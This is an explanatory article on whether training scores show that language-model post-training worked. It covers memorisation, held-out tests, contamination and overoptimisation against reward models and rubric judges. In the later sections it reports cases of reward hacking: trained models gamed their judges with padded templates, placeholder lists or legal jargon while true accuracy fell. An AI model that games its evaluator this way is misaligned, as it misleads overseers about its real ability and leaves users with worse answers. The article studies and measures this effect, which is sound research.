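# Training scores as evidence that post-training worked: memorisation, evaluator overfitting and held-out tests

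## Post-training and what its own records measure

Post-training is all the training a language model receives after it has learned to predict text from a large corpus. It turns a model that can continue a document into one that answers questions, follows instructions, works through mathematics and declines some requests. Developers who claim that a round of post-training worked usually cite scores, and the most readily available scores come from the training run itself. These measure how well the model does on the prompts it was trained on, as judged by the grader used in training. A rise in these scores can overstate the model's improvement, because the model may have improved on those prompts but not on others, or may earn higher grades without doing better work.

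### How developers post-train a model

Most pipelines begin with supervised fine-tuning (SFT). The developer collects prompts, each paired with a response worth copying, and adjusts the model's weights to make those responses more probable. For each token (a word or a piece of one) in the response, the model computes a probability given the prompt and the response so far. Training lowers the sum of the negative logarithms of these probabilities. Zhang, Liu and Wei (2026) note in *WildTrace* that the sum typically covers only the response, with the prompt serving as context.

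Preference training uses comparisons between responses. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people rank several answers to the same prompt, and the developer trains a second network, the reward model, to predict their rankings. The language model then writes responses, the reward model scores them, and reinforcement learning (RL) makes the higher-scoring ones more likely. A reward model approximates the preferences of whoever supplied the rankings, and *Large Language Models* (2026), an overview for engineers, lists the narrow population of labellers among the method's main limitations. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains the language model on pairs of preferred and rejected responses, without a reward model. It raises the likelihood of the preferred response relative to the rejected one, measuring both against a reference copy of the model. Developers can also replace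 the human raters with a language model. For the preference data in *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025), the report on an open model family from the Allen Institute for AI (AI2), GPT-4o rated responses for helpfulness, truthfulness, honesty and instruction-following.

Where a program can check the answer, RL needs no learned reward model. *Tulu 3* (2024) pairs each prompt with a function that returns pass or fail. Its prompts come from GSM8K (school word problems), MATH (harder competition problems) and instructions with a constraint that code can verify. Here, "evaluator" means whatever assigns the score that training then raises: a reward model, a language-model judge, a rubric, an answer checker or a test suite.

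A full pipeline runs these methods in sequence. AI2 trained the reasoning version of *Olmo 3* (2025) with SFT, then DPO, then RL against verifiers. Zhang and colleagues ran the same three stages on the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 base model, using 2.15 million question–response pairs for SFT, 260,000 preference pairs for DPO and 170,000 prompts for RL.

### One prompt through a training step

In group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a common RL algorithm, the model first writes a group of responses to each prompt. The default group size in Hugging Face's *GRPO Trainer*, an open implementation, is eight. For example, a prompt might ask how many rolls a baker has left after filling 6 trays with 12 rolls each and selling 50. The eight responses differ because sampling is random. Suppose four of them reach the right answer, 22, but one of those four hits the length limit before it finishes.

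*From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence* (2026), a study that retrained small OLMo 2 models with AI2's scripts, gave a score of 0 to any response that did not end with the end-of-text marker, whatever the verifier would have awarded. Under that rule, the evaluator gives three of the eight responses a 1 and the other five a 0.

GRPO subtracts the group's mean score, 0.375, from each score and divides the result by the standard deviation, about 0.48. This gives the three successes an "advantage" of +1.29 and the five failures one of −0.77. The update raises the probability of the tokens in the successes and lowers that of the tokens in the failures, with a limit on how much a single step can change them. Some developers add a penalty for drifting from a reference copy of the model, though Hugging Face leaves it off by default. If all eight responses had scored the same, every advantage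 would have been zero and the prompt would have contributed nothing to the update.

A training trace consists of a prompt, one response and its score, and the training score is the average score over the traces. Hugging Face's trainer logs the average reward, its spread, the share of prompts whose responses all got the same score, the length of responses and the share that hit the length limit. It logs the text of prompts and responses only if the developer turns that option on. Outsiders may see even less. AI2 publishes its training scripts, but *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence* reports that the logged configurations of AI2's OLMo 2 RL runs are not public, and that the learning rates in the experiments' names differ from the one in the published commands.

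SFT and DPO leave a different record because the model generates no responses during training. The log holds the loss on responses supplied to the model. To get a training score after SFT, a developer has to run the model on the training prompts and grade its answers.

### What a rising score establishes

A rising training score shows that the optimiser's updates move the model towards what the evaluator rewards. It also shows that the model can learn the task from this signal, which is not guaranteed when most groups of responses fail outright.

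The reward curve is most useful when training breaks down, and a collapsing curve is good reason to discard a run. *Let the Batch Decide, On- or Off-Policy* (2026) compares GRPO with a new algorithm, P3O, when the model generates its responses in low-precision arithmetic. GRPO's reward curve was less stable than P3O's, and its model also did worse on five held-out mathematics benchmarks. By iteration 30 the GRPO model solved fewer problems than the untrained model, however many attempts each was allowed, while the P3O model still solved more.

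A healthy curve supports much less, partly because of how developers compute it. Under the end-of-text rule above, a model that learns to finish within the limit will score higher even if its arithmetic hasn't changed. Finishing in time is an improvement, but readers could mistake it for better arithmetic. The average can also understate progress. Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, permanently drop any prompt that the model already solves at least 90% of the time, which leaves only the harder prompts in the average.

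It is less certain that the gain carries over to anything else. *MidTool* (2026) compares models that had extra training on tool use before RL with models that had none. The models without the extra training closed much of the reward gap during RL, but the gap on outside benchmarks persisted. The paper concludes that RL reward mainly reflects adaptation to the training environment. *On the Implicit Reward Overfitting and the Low-rank Dynamics in RLVR* (2026) similarly found that standard GRPO reached clearly higher training rewards than a variant that periodically reduces each weight update to its main component, but had no matching advantage on tests.

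*CircuitLens* (Chen, Jiao and colleagues, 2026) reports a correlation of −0.18 between training reward and later benchmark accuracy across its runs. The runs used different selections of problems, so a high reward may only mean that a selection was easy for the model. They also all trained one of two small Qwen mathematics models, which limits how far the result generalises. The selection with the highest reward, 0.775, and another that reached only 0.265 ended within half a point of each other on GSM8K, well inside the spread between repeated runs. The result is a good reason not to rank such runs by their reward, but it is weak evidence about whether reward and ability diverge within a single run.

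Plenty of evidence also shows that RL gains can be real. *PRISM* (2026) tested two models on the 2026 edition of AIME, an American mathematics competition. The problems appeared only after all the training runs had ended, and both models had improved steadily on them over the course of RL. *Why Does Reinforcement Learning Generalize?* (2026) reports that models trained by RL on mathematics alone also got better at commonsense and science questions. A rising training score is therefore often a sign of some real improvement, but it doesn't show how much.

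### Splitting the overstatement into three

The claim at issue is that post-training raised the true quality of the model's responses in the situations where people will use it. Write G(prompts, evaluator) for the gain from before to after: the trained model's average score on those prompts, minus the earlier model's, with that evaluator grading both. Let T stand for the training prompts, N for new prompts of the same kind and U for prompts from real use; let J be the judge that guided training and Q true quality. The developer reports G(T, J). The claim concerns G(U, Q). One can get from one to the other by changing a single thing at a time:

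G(T, J) − G(U, Q) = [G(T, J) − G(N, J)] + [G(N, J) − G(U, J)] + [G(U, J) − G(U, Q)]

The intermediate terms cancel, so the equation holds for any numbers as long as every score is on the same scale. Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) made a similar split for image recognition in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* They collected new test images by the original procedure and found that accuracy on ImageNet fell by 11 to 14 points. They divided the fall into adaptation to the old test set, a shift in the kind of image, and chance. Their split has no term for a faulty evaluator, but one is needed when language models are trained against judges and reward models.

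The following figures are invented. The score is the percentage of responses that the grader accepts.

| Prompts | Grader | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|
| Training prompts | Training judge | 30 |
| New prompts of the same kind | Training judge | 20 |
| Prompts from real use | Training judge | 12 |
| Prompts from real use | Independent experts | 5 |

The developer reports 30 points and the users get 5. Of the 25-point overstatement, 10 points come from the training prompts, 8 from the move to real use and 7 from the judge.

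The model gained the 10 points only on the prompts it trained on. The obvious cause is memorisation, which means success that depends on having stored particular examples and does not carry over to new ones. A held-out test consists of material that the developer used neither to train the model nor to choose between versions of it, so the reported figure excludes these points. Khatri and colleagues set aside 1,000 of their roughly 53,000 mathematics prompts for this purpose, because their runs went through the training prompts several times. The precaution matters less on a first pass, because in RL the model answers each prompt before training on it. This fits *Rethinking RL Evaluation* (2025), which found that the difference in performance between training and new prompts was large after SFT and close to zero after RL.

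Contamination, the presence of test questions, answers or close equivalents in the training data, invalidates the held-out test. If post-training included the supposedly new prompts, the figure in the second row of the table would rise from 20 towards 30. The 10-point difference would then disappear from the measurements, although users would still get 5.

The 8 points come from the difference between the training examples and what people ask. Prompts from real use are out of distribution, meaning that they come from a different kind of source, task or situation than the training examples. A held-out set drawn from the training pool cannot reveal this difference, even if it is uncontaminated. In small-batch runs by Khatri and colleagues, scores on outside benchmarks stalled early while the score on the 1,000 held-out prompts kept rising, although the two generally moved together across their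 experiments. It is also hard to ensure that new test examples are of the same kind as the old ones. Recht and colleagues copied the original procedure as closely as they could and still attributed most of the lost accuracy to slightly harder images.

Testing on new prompts does not remove the remaining 7 points, which are the gap between the training judge's scores and the experts', so detecting them requires a different grader. *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) shows how to set up such an experiment. Cheaper verifiers supply the rewards during training on medical, financial and legal tasks, and a more trusted "golden" verifier, Claude Opus 4.6 in the main results, grades the trained models afterwards. Changing the golden verifier requires no further training. The paper concludes that mistaken rewards did rather little harm, so this part of the overstatement need not be large. However,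 a golden verifier is still a language model and expert graders also make mistakes, so their scores are not direct observations of Q, though there is more reason to trust them.

How the 25 points divide depends on the order of the changes. Had the experts graded the training prompts first, the judge's share might have been more or less than 7, with the other shares shifting to keep the total at 25. In any order, a developer who holds out prompts properly, keeps the same judge and reports a gain of 20 has followed standard practice and still overstates the benefit fourfold. Keeping the same judge is also convenient, since training and evaluation increasingly share the same environment code, as Lambert observes in *The Evolution of Frontier Model Evaluation*.

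All four figures in the table assume a single run, fixed in advance. Developers usually choose among many runs, and keeping the one that scores best on a measure inflates the figure for that measure, because the top score is partly luck. Even the experts' 5 would be too high if developers had used the experts' grades to choose the run. AI2's account of OLMo 2 shows how naturally developers use test scores to guide training. When the 13-billion-parameter model scored lower on GSM8K and MATH after its first RL pass than an earlier development version had, the team ran two more passes, one on each benchmark's training set. According to Lambert, laboratories work on about 50 prioritised evaluations in this way, and none discloses which public benchmarks it held out.

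## Fitting the training examples

In the invented example, 10 of the 30 points appeared only on the training prompts. In practice, that share depends mainly on the training method and on how many times the model is trained on the same examples.

In SFT, a worked solution of 500 tokens gives the optimiser 500 targets. The optimiser can lower the loss on all of them by making that exact wording more probable, whether or not the model could have solved the problem itself. The loss therefore keeps falling even when the model has stopped learning the method and is only memorising the text.

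RL gives the model much less to store than SFT does. In the GRPO step described above, a prompt contributes eight pass-or-fail scores, and the update can only reinforce text the model has already produced. A group with identical scores changes nothing, so training stops reinforcing answers the model always gets right, and the model cannot learn the answer to a problem it never solves. RL should therefore memorise more slowly than SFT, although several passes over the same prompts can still do damage.

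### Repeated passes of supervised fine-tuning

Fesser, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *How Post-Training Shapes Biological Reasoning Models*, trained more than 100 small models on questions that combine text with DNA, RNA or protein data. They tested the models on examples like the training data and also on unseen molecular networks (DNA), an unseen disease (RNA) and two unseen species (protein). On the DNA task, a 1.7-billion-parameter model's accuracy on familiar networks rose from about 0.68 after one pass through the training data to about 0.90 after 16. Its accuracy on unseen networks peaked at around 0.73 after two to four passes and fell to about 0.68 after 32. A developer who tested only on familiar networks would have kept training long after the model had begun to get worse on unseen ones.

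Adding training examples was safer than making more passes over the same ones. With a single pass over the protein data, increasing the examples from 4,000 to 20,000 raised a 4-billion-parameter model's score on the unseen species from about 0.24 to just above 0.30, on a scale from 0 to 1. Most of that gain came from the first half of the data. The protein results come from one training run per setting, and the RNA task has only one unseen disease, so the general pattern is more reliable than the exact peaks.

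Overtraining can also lead a developer to pick the wrong model for the next stage. In *Quagmires in SFT-RL Post-Training*, Kang, Kuchnik and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned Llama 3 8B and Mistral NeMo 12B on mathematics solutions, varying the amount of data, the number of passes and the selection of examples. They then put each version through RL and compared its accuracy on seven mathematics benchmarks before and after. Their "SFT score" is therefore a benchmark score, which should be more trustworthy than a training score, but it was still misleading. Eight passes over the same examples gave a better score after SFT than two passes did, but a worse model after RL. Training on the shortest solutions also produced quick early gains but a lower final result.

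The problem showed up in the loss on held-out solutions, which eventually rose sharply with more passes, even while benchmark accuracy kept improving. Both can happen at once because accuracy requires only a correct final answer, whereas the loss depends on how probable the model makes someone else's correct solution. A plausible explanation is that the overtrained model had narrowed to a few ways of writing a solution, which could still reach the answer but gave RL less variety to select from.

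The other useful predictor was pass@k, the chance that at least one of k sampled answers is correct. If a model makes n attempts at a problem and c of them succeed, the estimate is

pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. A model that succeeds in 8 of 256 attempts has a pass@1 of only 3%, but its pass@64 is about 90%. RL can reinforce those rare successes. The table gives the rank correlation between each measure after SFT and the model's accuracy after RL, where 1 would mean a perfect ranking.

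| What varied in SFT | Model | Benchmark accuracy | Held-out loss | pass@64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amount of data and number of passes | Llama 3 8B | 0.75 | 0.94 | 0.95 |
| Amount of data and number of passes | Mistral NeMo 12B | 0.78 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| Selection of examples | Llama 3 8B | 0.69 | not comparable | 0.94 |
| Selection of examples | Mistral NeMo 12B | 0.70 | not comparable | 0.98 |

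The lower rows omit held-out loss because each selection has its own validation set. The upper rows cover only 16 Llama models and 10 Mistral models, and Kang and colleagues report the best of several RL runs and checkpoints for each, so the final scores partly reflect luck. Benchmark accuracy was still useful, since a correlation of 0.7 or more ranks most candidates correctly. Some repetition can also help, as two passes over half the examples usually beat one pass over all of them, both before and after RL. The result concerns only readiness for RL, since the overtrained models did better on the seven benchmarks at the end of SFT.

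### The first pass of reinforcement learning

*ReSyn* (2026) describes how RL against verifiers scores the model's answers before updating the model on them. During the first pass through the prompts, every score therefore comes from a prompt on which this run has not yet trained the model. The score on the 5,000th prompt comes from a model that has trained on the previous 4,999, so it is much like a held-out test score. In the invented example, the first-pass curve would be close to the 20 points for new prompts, not the 30 for training prompts.

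The match is imperfect because the training set may contain near-copies of the same problem, an earlier stage of post-training may have used the same prompts, or the model may know the answers from pretraining. In the first pass of SFT, the loss on each example is also computed before the model trains on it. But that loss measures the probability the model assigns to the supplied wording, so a developer can't use it to tell how many problems the model would solve.

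Testing on held-out prompts does not protect against a faulty evaluator. In one run in *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (2026), the training evaluator gave the model a score of 0.940 on held-out prompts, while the exact reward fell from 0.731 to 0.667.

Scores on fresh prompts can also rise simply because the model has learned the expected response format. *Where and What to Reward?* (2026) compares RL runs with different training prompts and sources of reward. After one pass, their scores on the coding benchmark HumanEval ranged from 7.3 to 73.2, and the paper attributes most of the spread to how quickly each run learned the format. By the fifth pass, the runs had similar scores on code and mathematics. A steep rise early in training may therefore mostly reflect the model learning to present its answers in a form that the checker accepts.

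After the first pass through the training prompts, the model has already been trained on every prompt it answers, so the training score is no longer a held-out test. *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference* (2026) describes a run of about 13 passes on programs in Dafny, a language whose verifier checks code against a specification. The average reward on validation problems fell below the training reward, which the paper calls consistent with overfitting. Harder validation problems could produce the same gap, so growth in the gap during the run is better evidence of overfitting than its size at the end.

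*Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) includes a mathematics training run in which every label was wrong. Average benchmark accuracy peaked near step 200 and then declined, while a run on clean labels improved until about step 600. Each pass through the data took about 200 steps, so the decline began at about the time the model started training on the same wrong labels again. The timing alone doesn't show whether the repetition caused the decline or the accumulation of bad updates did.

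### The Oracle Performance Gap

Comparing a model's accuracy on its training questions with its accuracy on test questions is a crude way to look for memorisation, because one set may be harder than the other. *Rethinking RL Evaluation* keeps the test questions fixed and changes the training data. One copy of the model trains on the benchmark's training split. Another, the "oracle", trains on the test split itself. Both then take the test. The Oracle Performance Gap (OPG) is

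OPG = (oracle's accuracy − ordinary model's accuracy) / oracle's accuracy

A large gap means that training on the exact questions helped. The experiments trained Qwen2.5 models with 3 and 7 billion parameters using GRPO for five passes, and kept the checkpoint that did best on validation.

On HeadQA, a set of multiple-choice questions from Spanish medical board exams, the 7-billion-parameter model scored 52.24% before RL, 75.20% after RL on the training split, and 75.60% after RL on the test split. The OPG is (75.60 − 75.20) / 75.60, or about 0.5%. Training on the test questions added only 0.4 points to the 23-point gain from the training split, and the 95% intervals of the two scores, ±0.66 and ±0.50, overlap. Across all four benchmarks and both model sizes, the OPG for RL ranged from −0.8% to 1.1%.

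SFT produced much larger gaps on most of the benchmarks. On MATH, the 7-billion-parameter model reached 42.00% after training on worked solutions from the training split and 64.20% after training on the test split, a gap of 34.6% relative to the test-split score. The gap on GSM8K was under 5%.

These SFT figures are a poor measure of memorisation, though. The untrained model scored 68.80% on MATH, so fine-tuning on the test questions made it worse at answering them. Its GSM8K score also fell, from 88.40% to 79.04%. A model that had stored the answers would have scored close to 100%. SFT also involved few updates. With the stated batch size of 512, five passes over 1,000 problems amount to about ten updates, against more than 300 for RL with its batch size of 16. The MATH comparison is therefore between two models that SFT had made worse to different degrees. On HeadQA, the scores listed for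 SFT on the test split equal those of the untrained models to the second decimal place, at both sizes, which suggests a copying error or training that had no effect.

The RL figures look sounder. A developer could say that RL taught the model something that carries over to new questions in the same benchmark. *Rethinking RL Evaluation* instead attributes the result to the benchmarks, arguing that their training and test questions are too alike for the split to distinguish a general skill from a narrow one, though both explanations can be true. The small gap is good evidence that memorising particular questions contributed little to the RL gains, and the paper found similarly small gaps with another RL algorithm, with Llama 3 8B and on question sets outside mathematics. These small gaps don't show how far the gains extend to questions unlike those in the training set.

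The gap is also limited as evidence, because a longer run might give a different result. The RL oracle stopped at 75.60%, so five passes were not enough for it to store the answers, and choosing checkpoints by validation performance favours those that have not yet overfitted. RL on a tenth of HeadQA's training questions took the model to 72.94%, which was enough for about nine-tenths of the full gain. A sample that small can't have taught the model much medicine, so it more likely learned something common to all the questions, such as how to work through the options and set out an answer.

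### Narrow learning within one subject

The same paper tested models at increasing distances from their training data, to look for learning that the ordinary split misses. It pooled 44,785 problems, mostly in mathematics, and used a sentence encoder to turn each into a vector, so that problems with similar wording and content lie close together. It then used RL to train a model on 2,000 problems from the centre of one cluster. It sorted the remaining problems by distance from that centre, divided them into five equal bins, and tested the model on 80 problems from each. The figures are the change in accuracy from the untrained model, in percentage points.

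| Model size | Nearest | 2 | 3 | 4 | Farthest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 billion | +2.25 | +1.25 | 0.00 | −1.00 | −3.75 |
| 7 billion | +7.25 | +6.50 | +5.00 | +1.25 | −2.50 |

With 80 problems in a bin, each problem is worth 1.25 points, so the larger model's drop in the farthest bin is two problems. If the trained and untrained models get different results on a fifth of the problems, the standard error of the difference is about 5 points, so no single negative figure is distinguishable from zero. The steady decline across all five bins at both sizes is harder to explain by chance, though the two models were tested on the same problems, so their results aren't independent.

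The results also depend on how distance is measured. The first version of *Rethinking RL Evaluation*, from October 2025, defined the bins differently and found a gain of 17.50 points in the nearest bin and 0.75 in the next. The untrained model had scored only 28.75% in that nearest bin, against more than 42% in all the others, so it had more room to improve there. The OPG of the larger model on DeepScaler, a collection of competition problems, also changed from −5.07% to 0.66% between the two versions. The distance test supports the claim that gains shrink as problems become less like the training set, but the claim that RL makes the model worse on distant problems needs a larger test.

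Training on one level of difficulty gave mixed results. A 7-billion-parameter model trained only on the hardest of five levels rose from 52% to 64% on its training problems but only from 50% to 52.5% on new problems of that level, which suggests that the training score overstated the gain. The 3-billion-parameter model gained only 3 points on its training problems but 25 on new ones. Both results are weak evidence, because the new sets seem to contain only 40 problems per level, judging by their steps of 2.5 points, and checkpoints were chosen differently for the two comparisons.

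### Transfer to other subjects

In *Breaking Barriers*, Hu, Zhu and colleagues (2025) compared 18 open models that had gone through RL with the models they started from, on 16 benchmarks in mathematics, code and "knowledge-intensive" subjects such as law, medicine and finance. On average, accuracy rose by 2.87 points in the subjects a model had trained on and fell by 3.19 points in the others.

Three of the 18 models account for the whole average difference of 6 points between familiar and unfamiliar subjects, and the median difference is about 2.5 points. One of the three, a 7-billion-parameter coding model, went from 0.5% to 76.8% on a set of easy programming problems. It probably scored so low at first because it was failing to answer in the required form. Still, 13 of the 18 models did better in their training subjects than outside them.

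The models also differed in data, algorithm and starting point, so Hu and colleagues ran a controlled experiment. They trained three copies of a 1.5-billion-parameter model with GRPO for one pass, each on 40,000 problems from a single domain. The mathematics copy gained 3.13 points on mathematics and lost 1.81 elsewhere. Its losses were mostly in the knowledge subjects, while most of its coding scores improved. The paper attributes the coding gains to the similar reasoning steps in mathematics and code. The effect outside the training subject also depends on the starting model. Llama 3.2 3B, given the same mathematics training, gained 6.47 points on mathematics and 1.41 elsewhere.

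RL does not always narrow a model that SFT has already specialised. When Fesser and colleagues continued training their best SFT checkpoints with RL, accuracy on the unseen DNA networks rose by about 0.05. The larger protein model gained roughly 0.08 on unseen species. Most of the improvement came in the first few passes.

Hu and colleagues attribute the growing gap between familiar and unfamiliar subjects to overfitting, but its timing suggests that memorising prompts was not the main cause. In a longer mathematics run, the gap was 2.06 points after 100 steps, 5.45 after 600 steps, when the first pass ended, and 6.19 after 1,200. Most of the gap had appeared before the model saw any problem twice. Their main one-pass run ended with a gap of 4.94, so differences of half a point between checkpoints mean little. The model was specialising in mathematics while still improving on mathematics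 problems it had not seen.

The copy trained on knowledge questions gives the clearest reason not to infer success from a training curve. Its average training reward rose by 71% in relative terms, compared with 21.7% for code and 9.7% for mathematics, yet it was the only one of the three models that got worse in its own domain. It did significantly worse than its starting point on the knowledge benchmarks, falling from 52.0% to 41.4% on finance and from 26.1% to 22.1% on medical exam questions, though it gained 2 points on questions about medical research papers. Repeated prompts can't explain the rise in reward, because training made only one pass through the data, and the researchers found 97% of rewards correct when they checked 100 by hand. The reward required the model's answer to match a reference string, so part of the rise may reflect learning to phrase answers as the checker expected.

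## Optimising against the evaluator used in training

A developer who trains on each prompt only once and tests on new prompts can still overstate the improvement, because evaluators make mistakes and training rewards the responses that benefit from them. In the invented example, the reported gain exceeded the benefit to users by 25 points, and this problem accounted for 7 of them. Researchers study the problem by scoring the same responses with two evaluators. The evaluator used in training gives the proxy score, and a more trusted evaluator, not used in training, gives the gold score. If the proxy score keeps rising while the gold score stalls or falls, the model is learning to score higher with the training evaluator without getting better at the task.

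### How optimisation finds an evaluator's errors

An evaluator that is right 99% of the time can still be wrong about most of the responses that training favours. Suppose the evaluator mistakenly scores 1% of a model's responses, all of them bad, above every good response. If a developer samples 100 responses and keeps the one with the highest score, the chance of keeping a bad one is 1 − 0.99^100, or about 63%. The evaluator is as accurate as before, but choosing the highest score favours responses that it overrates.

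RL does a similar search and stores the result in the model's weights. If training penalises drift from the starting model, the ideal result of training is to multiply each response's starting probability by exp(r/β) and rescale, where r is the proxy score and β is the strength of the penalty. With β at 0.1, the probability of a response that scores 1.0 rises by a factor of e^5, or about 148, relative to one that scores 0.5. The evaluator's errors therefore matter most among the highest-scoring responses, because the trained model rarely writes low-scoring ones.

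In *Chasing the Tail*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) calculated how a proxy's errors affect the win rate of a model trained against it. With a proxy that reversed the order of the best responses, results looked acceptable while the model stayed close to its starting point, but the model's win rate against the starting model collapsed as training moved it further away. With a proxy that ranked only the top 10% of responses correctly, the model soon came close to the best achievable win rate. The calculation assumes that the proxy score depends only on true quality, so it leaves out errors such as a preference for long answers, which gives equally good responses different scores.

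New prompts do not expose such errors, because they usually concern features of a response that the model can reproduce on any prompt. If a rubric requires a "well-organised" answer and the judge accepts anything that opens with a bulleted summary, the model can learn to open every answer that way and earn the point on prompts it has never seen. If the same judge grades the held-out test, those points count as improvement there, just as they did in training. One example is the run described earlier, in which the held-out score was high while the exact reward fell.

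### Proxy and gold curves

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured how the two scores diverge. Collecting enough human ratings would have cost too much, so they used a 6-billion-parameter reward model, the gold model, in place of human judgement. They trained proxy reward models, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters, on 100,000 pairs of responses labelled by the gold model. They then optimised a language model against each proxy and recorded both the proxy's score and the gold model's. They treated the gold model's score as the truth, so any divergence is the proxy's error.

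They optimised separately with RL and with best-of-n sampling. In best-of-n sampling, the model generates n responses and the proxy selects the one it scores highest. This doesn't change the model's weights, so it shows the effect of selection alone.

To measure how far optimisation had moved the model, they used the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. Write π(y) for the probability that the optimised model produces response y, and π₀(y) for the starting model's probability. Then

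KL = the average of log[π(y) / π₀(y)] over responses y from the optimised model

The divergence is zero if the two models behave identically, and it grows as the optimised model favours responses that the starting model rarely produced. For best-of-n it has a simple formula, with natural logarithms:

KL = log n − (n − 1)/n

The formula comes from the percentile rank u of the selected response. A single random response is equally likely to have any rank between 0 and 1, whereas the rank of the best of n responses has density n·u^(n−1). Averaging the logarithm of that density gives the result. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (Wahi, 2026) treats the formula as an upper bound, which is the safer reading when responses can repeat or tie.

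Let d be the square root of the KL divergence, and set the starting model's gold score to zero. For best-of-n, Gao and colleagues found that

gold score = d(a − bd)

The constant a is the initial rate at which the gold score improves, and b determines how quickly the proxy's errors reduce the gain. The table uses invented values, a = 1 and b = 0.25.

| Responses sampled (n) | KL | d | Gold score |
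|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| about 6 | 1 | 1 | 0.75 |
| about 147 | 4 | 2 | 1.00 |
| about 22,000 | 9 | 3 | 0.75 |
| about 24 million | 16 | 4 | 0 |

The gold score peaks at d = a/(2b), which here is 2. Choosing from 22,000 responses gives the same quality as choosing from six, and choosing from 24 million gives no improvement over a single response. The average proxy score never falls, because adding candidates cannot lower the highest score among them. A developer who saw only the proxy score would think that more sampling always helped.

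Gao and colleagues chose the formula from runs with up to 1,000 samples, then tested it with up to 60,000. It still fitted, which is better evidence than a curve fitted after the fact. For RL, a slightly different formula fitted, d(a − b log d), which also rises and then falls. RL produced a much larger KL divergence for the same change in score, so a given divergence does not mean the same amount of optimisation under both methods.

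Larger proxies had a smaller b, so optimising against them did less damage at the same distance. The size of the language model mattered less. A 6-billion-parameter model reached its peak gold score at almost the same divergence as a 1.2-billion-parameter one, with a similar gap between proxy and gold scores. This comparison covers only two sizes, and Gao and colleagues warn that the pattern may break down once models are capable enough to manipulate an evaluator deliberately.

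*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found the same pattern in DPO and related methods, which do not use a separate reward model. The gold score was GPT-4's comparison of responses with human-written answers, and win rates followed the RL formula. Correcting for response length changed the trade-off between divergence and win rate but did not prevent the decline, and may have made it worse.

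### When the gold score keeps rising

A flawed proxy does not always cause the true score to decline. Wahi gives the example of a proxy that equals the true score plus a constant. Every proxy score is wrong, but the ranking is correct, and best-of-n depends only on the ranking, so it still picks the best response. Wahi also cites theoretical work in which the true score falls from the start, or falls and later recovers, so the rise and fall in the table is only one possible pattern.

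Random errors in the proxy score inflate the reported gain but don't reverse the real one. Suppose the proxy score is the sum of the gold score and independent noise, both normally distributed. If the gold score has variance V and the noise has variance W, a response x points above average on the proxy score is expected to be x·V/(V + W) points above average on the gold score. With equal variances, a response 4 points above average on the proxy score is expected to be 2 points above average on the gold score. Selecting more strongly for the proxy score therefore still improves the responses, but by half as much as the proxy score suggests.

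Gao and colleagues instead attribute the decline mainly to responses unlike those the proxy was trained on. If longer answers are usually better in the training data, a reward model may learn to score longer answers higher at any length. Optimisation then produces answers far longer than any in the data, and the extra length does not help and may do harm.

So a gold score that is still rising does not confirm the size of the proxy's gain. Wahi describes a production system in which a revised prompt raised a judge's pass rate for the model's stated reasons from 23.1% to 80.0%. The revision had introduced vocabulary that the judge favoured, but the system's precision in identifying defects did not change. This is a single case from Wahi's own earlier work, but it shows why looking only for a decline in precision is not enough.

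### Medical and scientific answers graded by rubric

Many developers now train models on open-ended questions by having a language-model judge grade each response against a list of criteria written for that prompt. The reward is the weighted share of criteria that the response meets. In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) used GRPO to train Qwen3-8B this way on medical prompts, with GPT-4o-mini as the judge. Every 20 steps, they tested the model on HealthBench-Hard, a set of 1,000 health prompts with criteria written by physicians. GPT-4o-mini and Claude Sonnet 4.6, a stronger judge from another company, both graded each response.

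At first both scores rose. The gold score, which came from the stronger judge, peaked at 31.2% near step 240 and had fallen by step 600, while the proxy score climbed to 72%. The gap between the two grew from 29 points to 44. A second run on science questions showed a steeper fall, from 67.5% to about 46%, on 368 prompts that were not in the training data.

The table gives average scores over steps 400 to 600, as percentages.

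| Prompts | Judge | Medical | Science |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training prompts | GPT-4o-mini | 98.0 | 94.8 |
| Test prompts | GPT-4o-mini | 68.5 | 87.6 |
| Test prompts | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 28.2 | 50.4 |

The drop from the first row to the second does not measure overfitting to the prompts, because the rows show levels of performance rather than gains and HealthBench-Hard is hard by design. The drop from the second row to the third comes entirely from changing the judge. The training judge scored the model far higher than the gold judge did, even though neither the prompts nor the criteria in the test sets had appeared in training. Repeated prompts cannot have started the decline, because 600 steps amounted to about 1.3 passes through the data and the medical score peaked well before the end of the first pass.

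Of the 7,608 criteria graded at step 600 of the medical run, 41.5% were accepted by GPT-4o-mini but rejected by Claude, and only 2.5% were the reverse. Late responses consisted largely of repeated headings and placeholder lists. In the science run, every late response reached the length limit.

The gold judge also makes mistakes. Yang and colleagues argue that a judge that was always too strict by the same amount would lower the whole gold curve but could not make it bend downwards. That is correct, but a judge that particularly disliked templates could make the curve fall as the model used more of them. The late responses make this explanation less likely, because a list of placeholders does little to help someone with a medical question.

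### Legal answers graded by appearance

Sahoo and Shenk (2026), in *Better Call Reward*, trained Qwen3-8B against a much cruder evaluator. It counted citations, legal terms and words, and ignored whether the answer was correct. The prompts were yes-or-no questions from 16 legal tasks. On 84 questions held out from training, accuracy fell over three early checkpoints as the proxy reward rose:

| Training step | Proxy reward | Accuracy on 84 questions |
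|---|---|---|
| 15 | −0.350 | 0.500 |
| 30 | −0.342 | 0.440 |
| 45 | −0.088 | 0.333 |

The fall from 0.500 to 0.333 means the model answered 14 fewer questions correctly. Each accuracy has a standard error of about 5 percentage points, so the difference between neighbouring checkpoints could be noise, but noise is a less likely explanation for the fall across all three. On a separate set of 320 questions, accuracy had dropped from 0.500 to 0.072 by the end of training, after 476 steps.

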